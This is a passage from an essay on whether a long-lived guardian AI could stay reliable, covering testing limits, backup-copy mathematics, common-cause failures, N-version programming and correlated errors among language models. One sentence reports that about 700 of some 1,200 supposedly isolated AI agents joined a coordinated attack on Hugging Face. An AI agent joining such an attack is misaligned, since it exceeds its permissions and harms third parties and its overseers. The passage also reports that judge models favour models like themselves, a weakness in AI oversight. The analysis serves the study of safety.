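To check in one year whether a system met even the century target, an experimenter would have to watch a thousand one-petabyte systems. If they were only just good enough, about seven would lose a bit (Rosenthal's simpler approximation gives five). To find those losses, the experimenter would have to compare nearly 10¹⁹ bits without a mistake. Moving the data to new equipment every five years does not make the target easier to meet, because the number of bits at risk each year is the same and each move can add errors. Rosenthal concludes that no feasible experiment could confirm such a system in time to be useful.

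His argument does not show that the system would fail. Engineers often work out the reliability of a whole system from tests of its parts, as the petabyte calculation does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept that this works well for mechanical and electronic equipment, but they object that it assumes the design is correct. The calculation covers parts that break but omits mistakes in the design that connects them.

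Software fails only through design mistakes, so they asked how much one can learn from watching a program run without failure. Their starting point is an observer who knows nothing about its failure rate beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Judged only on its record, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again. Civil aircraft rules require less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours, and a system would need to run perfectly for 10⁹ hours, about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹. A guardian AI that had worked perfectly for a century would have a one in ten million chance of lasting another billion years. For a 99 per cent chance, it would need to have run for 99 billion years without failure.

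Fixing the faults that testing finds helps less and less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

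A designer may have good reasons to trust a program before the first test, but then the confidence comes from those reasons and hardly at all from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. Past success with the same method gives limited support. If a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, their formula for an observer without prior beliefs puts the chance that the eleventh is good at 11 in 12.

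*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) concludes that the earlier message is still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, so test length was less of an obstacle. The doubt was now whether the simulated surroundings and the program that judges the answers could be trusted. The paper also objects that others had wrongly attributed a fixed numerical limit to the earlier work, since how much one can claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

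They suggested an argument that suits long-lived systems. Even a very low failure rate adds up over a billion years, but a program with no design mistakes will never fail because of one. If someone has good grounds to be 99 per cent confident that a program has no design mistakes, that confidence holds for any length of time. Proof is the natural way to gain such confidence, but a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Any change to the program also reopens the question of whether it has mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a correction can introduce a new mistake, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make things. A guardian AI whose keepers replaced its hardware for a million years would need a great many changes to its program.

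## Can a system that keeps copying itself survive forever?

The lifetime given by the formula is finite for any fixed number of copies. For a guardian to have any chance of never failing, its owner has to keep adding copies. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many are needed.

Their model divides time into periods. In each period every copy disappears with probability μ, whatever happens to the others, and the owner replaces it from a surviving copy. The system dies only if all *N* copies disappear in the same period, which has probability μ^*N*. With *N*(*t*) copies in period *t*, the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product

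*P* = (1 − μ^*N*(1)) × (1 − μ^*N*(2)) × (1 − μ^*N*(3)) × …

If the number of copies stops growing, every later factor is the same number below one, so the product is zero.

This conclusion holds even if the copies are not independent and their number fluctuates. *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct* (Jagers and Zuyev, 2020) proves it for any population with a ceiling *K*. The population may exceed the ceiling, but from there it does not grow on average. The proof also assumes that the next change in size always has at least some fixed probability ε of being a single death. Whenever the population is below *K*, it therefore has a probability of at least ε^(*K* − 1) of dying out through an unbroken run of at most *K* − 1 deaths. Since the population keeps returning below the ceiling, such a run eventually happens. If the population tends to grow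 whenever it is below the ceiling, the time to extinction can increase exponentially with *K*. A guardian with a budget for only a limited number of copies is such a population.

### How slowly the copies can grow

The infinite product is above zero if the sum of μ^*N*(*t*) over all periods is finite and no single factor is zero. Adding one copy per period is enough, because the sum is then the geometric series μ + μ² + μ³ + …, which is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that far fewer copies are enough, namely *N*(*t*) = log_*a*(*t*), where *a* is any number between 1 and 1/μ.

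1. The chance of total loss in period *t* is μ^(log_*a*(*t*)). This equals *t*^*b*, where *b* = log_*a*(μ), because both expressions have the same logarithm.
2. If *a* is below 1/μ, then μ is below 1/*a*, so *b* is below −1.
3. The sum of *t*^*b* over all *t* is finite whenever *b* is below −1, because the area under the curve *x*^*b* from 1 to infinity is finite.

Suppose μ = 0.1, so *a* has to be below 10, and let *a* = 5. Since log₅ of a billion is 12.9, the system needs about 13 copies after a billion periods. The formula gives zero copies for the first period, so the owner has to start with one and round up from there. The second copy arrives in period 6, the third in period 26 and the fourth in period 126.

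The table compares this schedule with one that uses *a* = 20, which is above the limit. The added risk is the number of periods in a stage multiplied by the chance of total loss per period.

| Copies | Chance of total loss per period | Periods at this stage, *a* = 5 | Added risk, *a* = 5 | Periods at this stage, *a* = 20 | Added risk, *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
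| 2 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 380 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 7,600 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 152,000 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 | 0.025 | 3 million | 30.4 |

Each new copy cuts the risk per period tenfold. When *a* = 5, each stage from the third onwards lasts five times as long as the one before, so the added risk halves each time and the total over all stages is 0.9. The chance of surviving forever is then about 40 per cent. When *a* = 20, each of those stages lasts twenty times as long as the one before, so the added risk doubles each time and eventual loss is certain. After a billion periods, this schedule has seven copies, compared with 13 when *a* = 5. When *a* = 10, every stage after the first adds 0.9, so the total is infinite and eventual loss is again certain.

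Most of the 0.9 comes from the first few periods, when there are only one or two copies. Keeping two more copies than the schedule requires divides the whole sum by 100, which lowers the chance of ever losing everything to 0.9 per cent. The system then has 15 copies after a billion periods. Each further copy divides the chance of loss by ten.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had already studied an owner who adds one disk a year and rebuilds any that fail. If each disk has only an even chance of surviving a year, the data have a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever. With μ = 0.1 the chance rises to 89 per cent, but the owner needs a billion disks after a billion years. The logarithmic schedule with two spare copies gives a higher chance with only 15 disks at that point.

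There is no slowest schedule that works, because an owner can always keep the same number of copies for one more period, which multiplies the chance of survival by a factor above zero. But if the number of copies never decreases, it must eventually exceed log(*t*)/log(1/μ) by a margin that grows without limit. For μ = 0.1, that formula gives one copy for every tenfold increase in age.

The system also needs to do little copying. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for how many copies each existing copy must produce per period uses the share of copies that disappear, μ, where it should use the share that survive, 1 − μ. When μ = 0.1, the corrected formula requires about 1.11 copies at the start of the next period for each survivor, including the survivor itself, while the printed formula gives ten. With thirteen copies, an average of 1.3 disappear per period, so nearly all the copying replaces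 lost copies.

The theorem counts the system as alive if one good copy remains and the owner can recognise it. If damage is silent and the owner has to take a majority vote, then at μ = 0.1 each extra copy reduces the chance of a wrong result by a factor of only about 1.7. The number of copies still grows logarithmically, but *a* must be below 1.67. With *a* = 1.5, the system needs about 51 copies after a billion periods.

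### When each copy becomes safer

Sandberg and Armstrong also consider a risk that falls over time. Suppose a copy disappears in period *t* with probability *k*/*t*^α. If α is above 1, the sum of these probabilities is finite, so a single copy has a chance of lasting forever without being copied. If α = 1, the sum grows without limit, but one extra copy, made at any time, is enough to give the system a chance of lasting forever. The chance of losing both copies in the same period is *k*²/*t*², which has a finite sum over all periods.

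For α between 0 and 1, they conclude that the number of copies must still grow logarithmically, but in this model a fixed number greater than 1/α is enough. The chance of losing *N* copies at once is *k*^*N*/*t*^(α*N*), and its sum over time is finite when *N* exceeds 1/α. The stricter condition comes from rescaling time so that the risk per unit of new time is constant. The new units cover longer and longer stretches of ordinary time, and the calculation in effect allows no repairs within a unit.

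The table gives the chance of surviving forever when *k* = 0.1.

| Each copy's risk in period *t* | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/√*t* | 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 0.1/*t* | 0 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1/*t*² | 84% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Steadily making each copy safer can therefore replace endlessly adding copies, provided that the copies' remaining risks are independent.

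### Copies that share their risks

Copies that orbit the same unstable star have correlated risks, and a large collection of backups might attract terrorists. Sandberg and Armstrong handle such cases by asking how many partly correlated copies, *M*, are as safe as *N* independent ones.

- Suppose a fraction *r* of the copies always live or die together, and the rest are independent. The linked copies count as one, so the chance of total loss is μ^(1 + (1 − *r*)*M*). If half of the copies are linked, 24 are as good as 13 independent ones.
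- If *M* has to be the square of *N*, the owner needs 169 copies after a billion periods in the worked case. Any polynomial penalty of this kind leaves the number growing only as a power of a logarithm.
- If *M* has to grow exponentially with *N*, the logarithm no longer helps. With *M* = 5^*N*, the owner needs about a billion copies after a billion periods.

All of these cases assume that adding copies can make the chance of total loss as small as we like. Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge that indefinite survival is impossible if the risk to the whole population never diminishes towards zero. Eubanks explains that if something destroys every copy with a constant probability ε per period, the chance of surviving *t* periods is at most (1 − ε)^*t*, which goes to zero however many copies there are.

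Suppose ε is one in a million and μ is 0.1. With six copies, the chance of total loss per period is about two in a million. A seventh copy reduces it to 1.1 in a million and an eighth to 1.01 in a million. Further copies barely reduce the risk, and the system lasts about a million periods on average. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, including mistakes by the system that detects and replaces lost copies. They would replicate that system too, but they concede that the overall design could still have a shared defect.

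Eubanks uses a simple game to show how identical copies share a risk. On each turn a player may act or sit out, and a player that acts on a deadly turn dies. Even turns and odd multiples of 999 are deadly, and all other turns are safe. Players that all act on every odd turn die together on turn 999, however many there are. A varied population survives if some members happen to sit that turn out, but replicas of one guardian would all follow the same rule.

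The speed of light prevents the number of copies from growing faster than the cube of time, but that limit is far above the logarithmic growth needed. However, the accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually stop the growth, and matter may one day be unable to store information at all, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "the ultimate common-mode risk".

### What a guardian would need

Whatever mixture of risks a system faces, its chance of surviving forever is exp(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard rate added up over all time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this to a civilisation endangered by its own technology, which can survive forever only if *H* is finite. A guardian's hazard rate has one part from independent losses and another from shared losses. Slowly increasing the number of copies makes the first part's total finite, and small if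 the owner starts with a few spares. Extra copies do not reduce the second part, so its total must be finite for some other reason.

A shared risk can fall steadily and still have an infinite total over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the danger grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* while safeguards divide it by (1 + *t*)². If *k* is 0.5, the total is finite. If *k* is 1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, as 1/√(1 + *t*), but the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the end. They also point out that a civilisation that stops developing keeps the hazard rate it had when it stopped. A guardian that froze the world in a fairly safe state would have the same problem unless it kept making that state safer.

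In *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security*, Toby Ord gives an example of risk falling fast enough to make permanent survival likely. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth each century after that, the chance of never suffering one is about 90.5 per cent. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks help in every later century, and technology may reach a ceiling and stop producing new dangers. But a ceiling would not make the old dangers rarer, and there is no reason to expect natural hazards such as nearby stellar explosions to become rarer by themselves.

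A guardian may not need its hazard rate to add up to a finite total over all time, since it only has to last as long as there is something to protect. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. A hazard rate that falls as 1/*t* can also be good enough. If the rate is one in a million per year for the first century and then falls this way, the guardian is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of failing within a billion years is only about 0.17 per cent. The shared hazard rate still has to fall by a factor of ten million in that time, to one in ten trillion per year.

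A long record without failure is poor evidence that the failure rate is falling. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without prior beliefs, a system's estimated chance of surviving a given further period rises the longer it has survived. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this happens even if the true rate is constant. "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed," he writes. Under the same formula, the chance of survival approaches zero as the time ahead grows, so someone who judges a guardian by its record alone should give it no chance of lasting forever, however long the record is.

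A long record of survival does help if there are separate grounds for believing that the total risk is finite. The system with μ = 0.1 and *a* = 5 starts with a 40 per cent chance of lasting forever. Once it has survived the first 25 periods, its remaining risk adds up to only 0.2, and that chance rises to 82 per cent.

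## What happens when the copies fail together?

Engineers use the term "common-cause failures" for losses that affect every copy at once. Their estimates of how often these failures occur give some idea of how hard it would be to make them as rare as a permanent guardian requires.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest method treats common-cause failures as a fixed share of all failures. Suppose that each of *n* replicas fails at rate λ and that its repair takes 1/μ on average. A fraction β of the failures have a cause that disables every replica, and the rest are independent. The independent failures destroy the data at the rate given by the earlier lifetime formula, with (1 − β)λ in place of λ. The shared failures add βλ, so the total rate of loss is

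*n*((1 − β)λ)^*n* / μ^(*n*−1) + βλ.

When the owner adds many copies, only the second term remains, and the mean lifetime of the data levels off near 1/(βλ), as with the error floor on Google's chips. The table applies this to Gray's disks, which each fail about once in 10,000 hours and take a day to repair.

| Copies | No shared failures | β = 1 in a million | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
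| 1 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 | 240 years | 240 years | 78 years | 11 years |
| 3 | 66,000 years | 62,000 years | 114 years | 11 years |
| 4 | 21 million years | 1.1 million years | 114 years | 11 years |
| 5 | 6.9 billion years | 1.1 million years | 114 years | 11 years |

If one failure in a hundred is shared, the third copy still helps a little, and the fourth and fifth are practically worthless.

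Finnveden's plan for keeping data for a billion years used five distant sites, each of which loses its copy about once in 1,000 days. If one loss in a million struck all five sites together, total loss would happen about once in 2.7 million years, or about 365 times in a billion years. Each site would lose its copy about 365 million times in that period. To keep the chance of even one total loss below 1 per cent, the chance that any given loss strikes all five sites must therefore be below about one in 37 billion.

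The required fraction depends on how reliable the sites are. If each site lost its copy only once a century, a β of one in a billion would be low enough. The limit applies to the product βλ, the rate of shared losses, which has to be below about once in 100 billion years in both cases. Preventing ordinary accidents lowers λ but usually raises β, because shared causes then make up more of the remaining failures.

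Engineers use values of β much higher than one in a billion. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has designers score a pair of redundant channels on matters such as physical separation and maintenance. The scores correspond to values of β between 0.5 and 10 per cent. With a β of 0.5 per cent, Finnveden's five sites would all lose their copies together about once in 550 years. Risk assessments of nuclear power plants have generally found that common causes are the main reason redundant safety systems are unavailable when needed.

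The comparison is somewhat unfair to the five sites because the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, while many such causes disable only two or three of five components. Nuclear engineers therefore often use alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* estimates these shares from events at American plants between 1997 and 2015. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also warned that uncertainties in such models may sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the danger. But even if the chance of losing all five sites together were a thousand times lower than the standard's best value, it would still be about 180,000 times too high.

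Sites on different continents also share fewer causes of failure than two pumps in one building. According to the NRC, engineers treat components as one common-cause group when they are similar in, for example, mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Replicas of a guardian AI on different continents would have different environments but the same mission and maker, and probably the same maintenance.

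### Programs written independently

Placing copies far apart does not protect against a mistake in the design. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program which fails on a particular input will always fail on it until somebody removes the fault. When such an input will arrive is uncertain. Identical copies fail on the same inputs, so for design faults β is 1.

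In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write separate programs from the same specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the results. If the programs fail independently, the calculation for redundant copies and voting also applies to them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists some early uses. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results kept differing. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when their results differed.

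These systems could stop when their programs disagreed. A guardian AI that did the same would leave people unprotected, so it would need a reliable majority.

Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students knew why independence mattered and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

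The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results for an input was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07 per cent of the inputs, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

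The table uses Knight and Leveson's counts to show how voting would have performed, averaged over every possible choice of programs from the 27.

| Programs voting | Majority fails, if failures were independent | Majority fails, from the actual results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 640 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 370,000 |

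Voting still helps: three programs voting together fail about 19 times less often than one. Each further pair of programs divides the failure rate by almost four, but would have divided it by about 700 or more if the programs had failed independently. When one program failed on an input, another chosen at random also failed on it about 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with a failure rate of 0.07 per cent across all inputs. The 1.8 per cent figure is within the range of β that IEC 61508 gives for pairs of redundant channels.

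The programmers often made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle at a chosen corner is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and more than one of these shared faults was in the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer.

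Knight and Leveson thought that mistakes that several programmers make might be hard to remove because they reflect the difficult parts of the problem, while a compiler or a test will probably catch a slip that only one person makes. If so, testing each program improves it but leaves behind the faults that programs share.

### The criticism and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them and answer point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process and had not used N-version programming as its inventors intended. They pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance,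 and only one pair of these was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares results, so it matters whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether their faults look alike. Many of the faults that caused coincident failures in their experiment seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. That team's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. After the programs were accepted, the team found eleven more faults, including one identical pair. That was a much higher proportion of identical faults than before.

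The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson had counted the system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and that a new count, in which the programs voted on each of the 241 results separately, gave the same outcome. Counting no answer as a failure seems right for a system that must always act, but it is too strict for one that can stop safely, as the railway signals could.

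*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later experiment led by NASA, which is the best evidence against the charge of carelessness. According to Knight and Leveson, students at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the UCLA team's, and one of the critics took part. On 921,000 inputs, the average program failed 0.6 per cent of the time, and three programs voting together failed 0.02 per cent of the time. The experimenters again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

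All of these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson stressed that their result applied to one application, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. They concluded that a reliability estimate based on independence may be far too optimistic. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot validate such an estimate when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

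### Why independent programmers fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained how separately written programs can have dependent failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on it, so θ(*x*) measures how difficult the input is.

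1. A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.
2. Once the input is fixed, two programs chosen separately fail on it independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Over all inputs, both therefore fail with probability E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on a random input would be E[θ]², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given input. The actual chance is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, the programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never meet. In Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, two coins each land tails 40 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another,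 and the conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time, not 25.

The excess can be very large when failures are rare. In one of their examples, almost 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 per cent of programs to fail. A single program fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas the independence model predicts that five would be enough.

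Some inputs may be so difficult that most programs fail on them (θ above ½), and on those inputs a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single version. As more versions are added, the system's failure rate then approaches a limit equal to the proportion of inputs with θ above ½ plus half the proportion with θ exactly ½. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions are best and adding more increases the failure rate. The vote among language-model answers in the Towers of Hanoi had the same weakness.

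The values of θ in these examples are invented, because the authors had no data to estimate it from. The examples prove that a floor is possible, but not that real programs have one. In the test with 27 programs, at most eight failed on any input, so that test shows no sign of a floor above about one in a million.

### Deliberate diversity

Hardware designers deliberately make redundant parts different. As Knight and Leveson note, they look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them. The software equivalent is to require each team to work differently, for example with different algorithms or tools.

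In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The chance that both programs fail is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and it can be negative. Suppose programs written with method A fail on 3 per cent of one kind of input and 1 per cent of another, method B has the opposite pattern, and the two kinds are equally common. Every program then fails 2 per cent of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.04 per cent of inputs. Two programs written with the same method fail together on 0.05 per cent, and one of each fail together on 0.03 per cent.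 Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for redundant hardware, where forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will be difficult for each method, so designers cannot simply choose methods with a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for the best arrangement when two programs out of three must agree. Littlewood and colleagues later found clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. It remains hard to measure how far the failures of a particular set of programs depend on each other.

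### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Writing *N* programs used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), large language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many programs for the same specification. A guardian AI could likewise consist of several models from different developers that vote on what to do. Several groups have studied whether such models would make different mistakes.

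Instances of a single system are not guaranteed to behave independently. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined the same attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models from different developers, using the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to 14,042 others. For each pair of models, it reports how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure is useful for voting because when two models make different mistakes, their disagreement at least shows that something is wrong.

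| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University | 71 | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. By the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm answers, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, rising to about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

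They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants on its list. Around 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked them randomly and independently. Some agreement between the models is legitimate, because a weak applicant deserves a low rating from all of them. But a guardian that relied on 20 models to notice dangers would also miss more than it would with independent models if they tended to overlook the same ones.

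Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. It compares the observed agreement between two models, *c*_obs, with the agreement *c*_exp expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

The score, κ, is 0 if the models agree no more than unrelated models would and 1 if they always agree with certainty. Two unrelated models that each answer 90 per cent of ten-option questions correctly will agree on about 81 per cent of them. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 90 per cent, κ is 0.47. The published measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

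Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. Changing the models' basic architecture may not be enough to make their mistakes differ.

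Similarity also affects models that check other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without access to the correct ones, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right on 71 per cent of questions and a Llama model right on 67 per cent. In a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

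The two studies tested models that are now old on multiple-choice questions, and their results may not hold for open-ended decisions. Faults in the questions may explain part of the trend. If the official answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous, good models will tend to give the same answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up more of the errors as models improve. Neither study establishes why the models resemble one another.

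*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. The figures are less alarming than they look, because some of the answers may have been in the training data, and because forecasters who share no bias will still have correlated errors when they predict the same uncertain events. If two careful people each give a 60 per cent chance to something that does not happen, both are wrong by 0.6 in the same direction. A comparison with independent human forecasters on the same questions would better show how much of the correlation is specific to AI.

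Models from different developers often share mistakes, and choosing better models does not seem to solve the problem. A vote among them would probably prevent some failures, as voting did among the students' programs, but no one has shown that each extra model would keep dividing the failure rate by the same large factor.

Diversity has a further drawback for a guardian meant to preserve one set of values. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution copy a stored mind exactly so that every replica makes the same decisions. Replicas that differ enough to catch each other's mistakes may also differ in what they value. If three replicas voted to ban a technology and two voted to allow it, the institution could not tell from the count whether the two were mistaken, the three were, or the five no longer shared a goal.

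## What stops commercial computers that were built to tolerate faults?

The evidence on shared failures so far comes mostly from power stations, student programs and test questions. Records from makers of fault-tolerant computers are closer to a guardian's situation. Tandem sold machines with a spare for every critical module, and its customers told the company when a system stopped anyway. In 1985 Gray studied seven months of these reports to find out why the systems had stopped.

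### What Tandem's customers reported

The reports covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 years of combined running time. Customers reported 166 failures, including a fire and a flood, so each system failed once every 7.8 years on average. Well-managed conventional systems of the time failed every week or two.

About a third of the failures were "infant mortality" in new products. Gray excluded these, along with failures of disks that customers had not duplicated, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause.

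| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures in one system | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 years | maintenance 25%, operators 9%, configuration 8% |
| Software | 25% | 50 years | Tandem's programs 21%, customers' programs 4% |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years | disks 7%, communications controllers 6%, other parts 5% |
| Environment | 14% | 87 years | power 9%, communications 3%, buildings 2% |
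| Unknown | 3% | | |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, and Gray put question marks beside the figures for operators, customers' programs and power.

Hardware redundancy worked very well. Gray calculated from device failure rates that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred, and he estimated that fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. His table implies about 19 hardware outages, or about 25 after allowing for unreported ones, so about one fault in 2,000 caused an outage. Perfect hardware would have lengthened the average time between system failures by only about a fifth.

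Gray thought customers reported only about half of all failures to Tandem. They reported nearly all the failures that were Tandem's fault, but an operator who had stopped a system by mistake was less likely to say so. Four large customers who kept careful records averaged one failure every four years, which fits his estimate. He also guessed that customers reported only 30 per cent of the failures their own programs caused, and correcting for that would raise software's share of failures to 30 per cent. This under-reporting probably makes hardware look like a bigger cause than it was.

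Administrators made 41 critical mistakes in 1,300 years of operation, and Gray was amazed that there were so few. The largest group of failures, about 25 per cent, occurred during maintenance, while someone was repairing or extending a running system. The figure is rough because he blamed maintenance for any failure that happened then. In the clear cases, a technician had typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module. If one of two modules is already out of service, unplugging the other stops the system.

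The lifetime formula for replicated data leaves out the damage that repairs can do. If one repair in a hundred wipes the good disk by mistake, Gray's pair of disks keeps its data for about 46 years instead of 240. A third copy would protect against a technician who pulls out the wrong disk, but not against a command that erases all three.

Gray also found that the statistics supported contradictory policies on change. New products and maintenance caused many of the failures, which is a reason to install proven equipment and leave it alone. But another Tandem study found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs whose fixes were available but not yet installed. The study recommended installing a software fix only if the bug was already causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release. For hardware it recommended the opposite, because skipping preventive maintenance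 was disastrous in the long run.

### Why most software faults vanished on retry

Tandem supplied about four million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing. That would leave several thousand bugs, which should have stopped systems far more often than once in 50 years. He reasoned that testing removes the bugs that appear every time, which he called Bohrbugs, and leaves those that need unusual circumstances, such as a full disk or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. He called the remaining bugs Heisenbugs because they tend to disappear when a programmer looks for them.

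Tandem's systems survived Heisenbugs in four steps.

1. A running program, or process, checks its inputs and results and stops as soon as it finds an error.
2. A backup process on another processor takes over.
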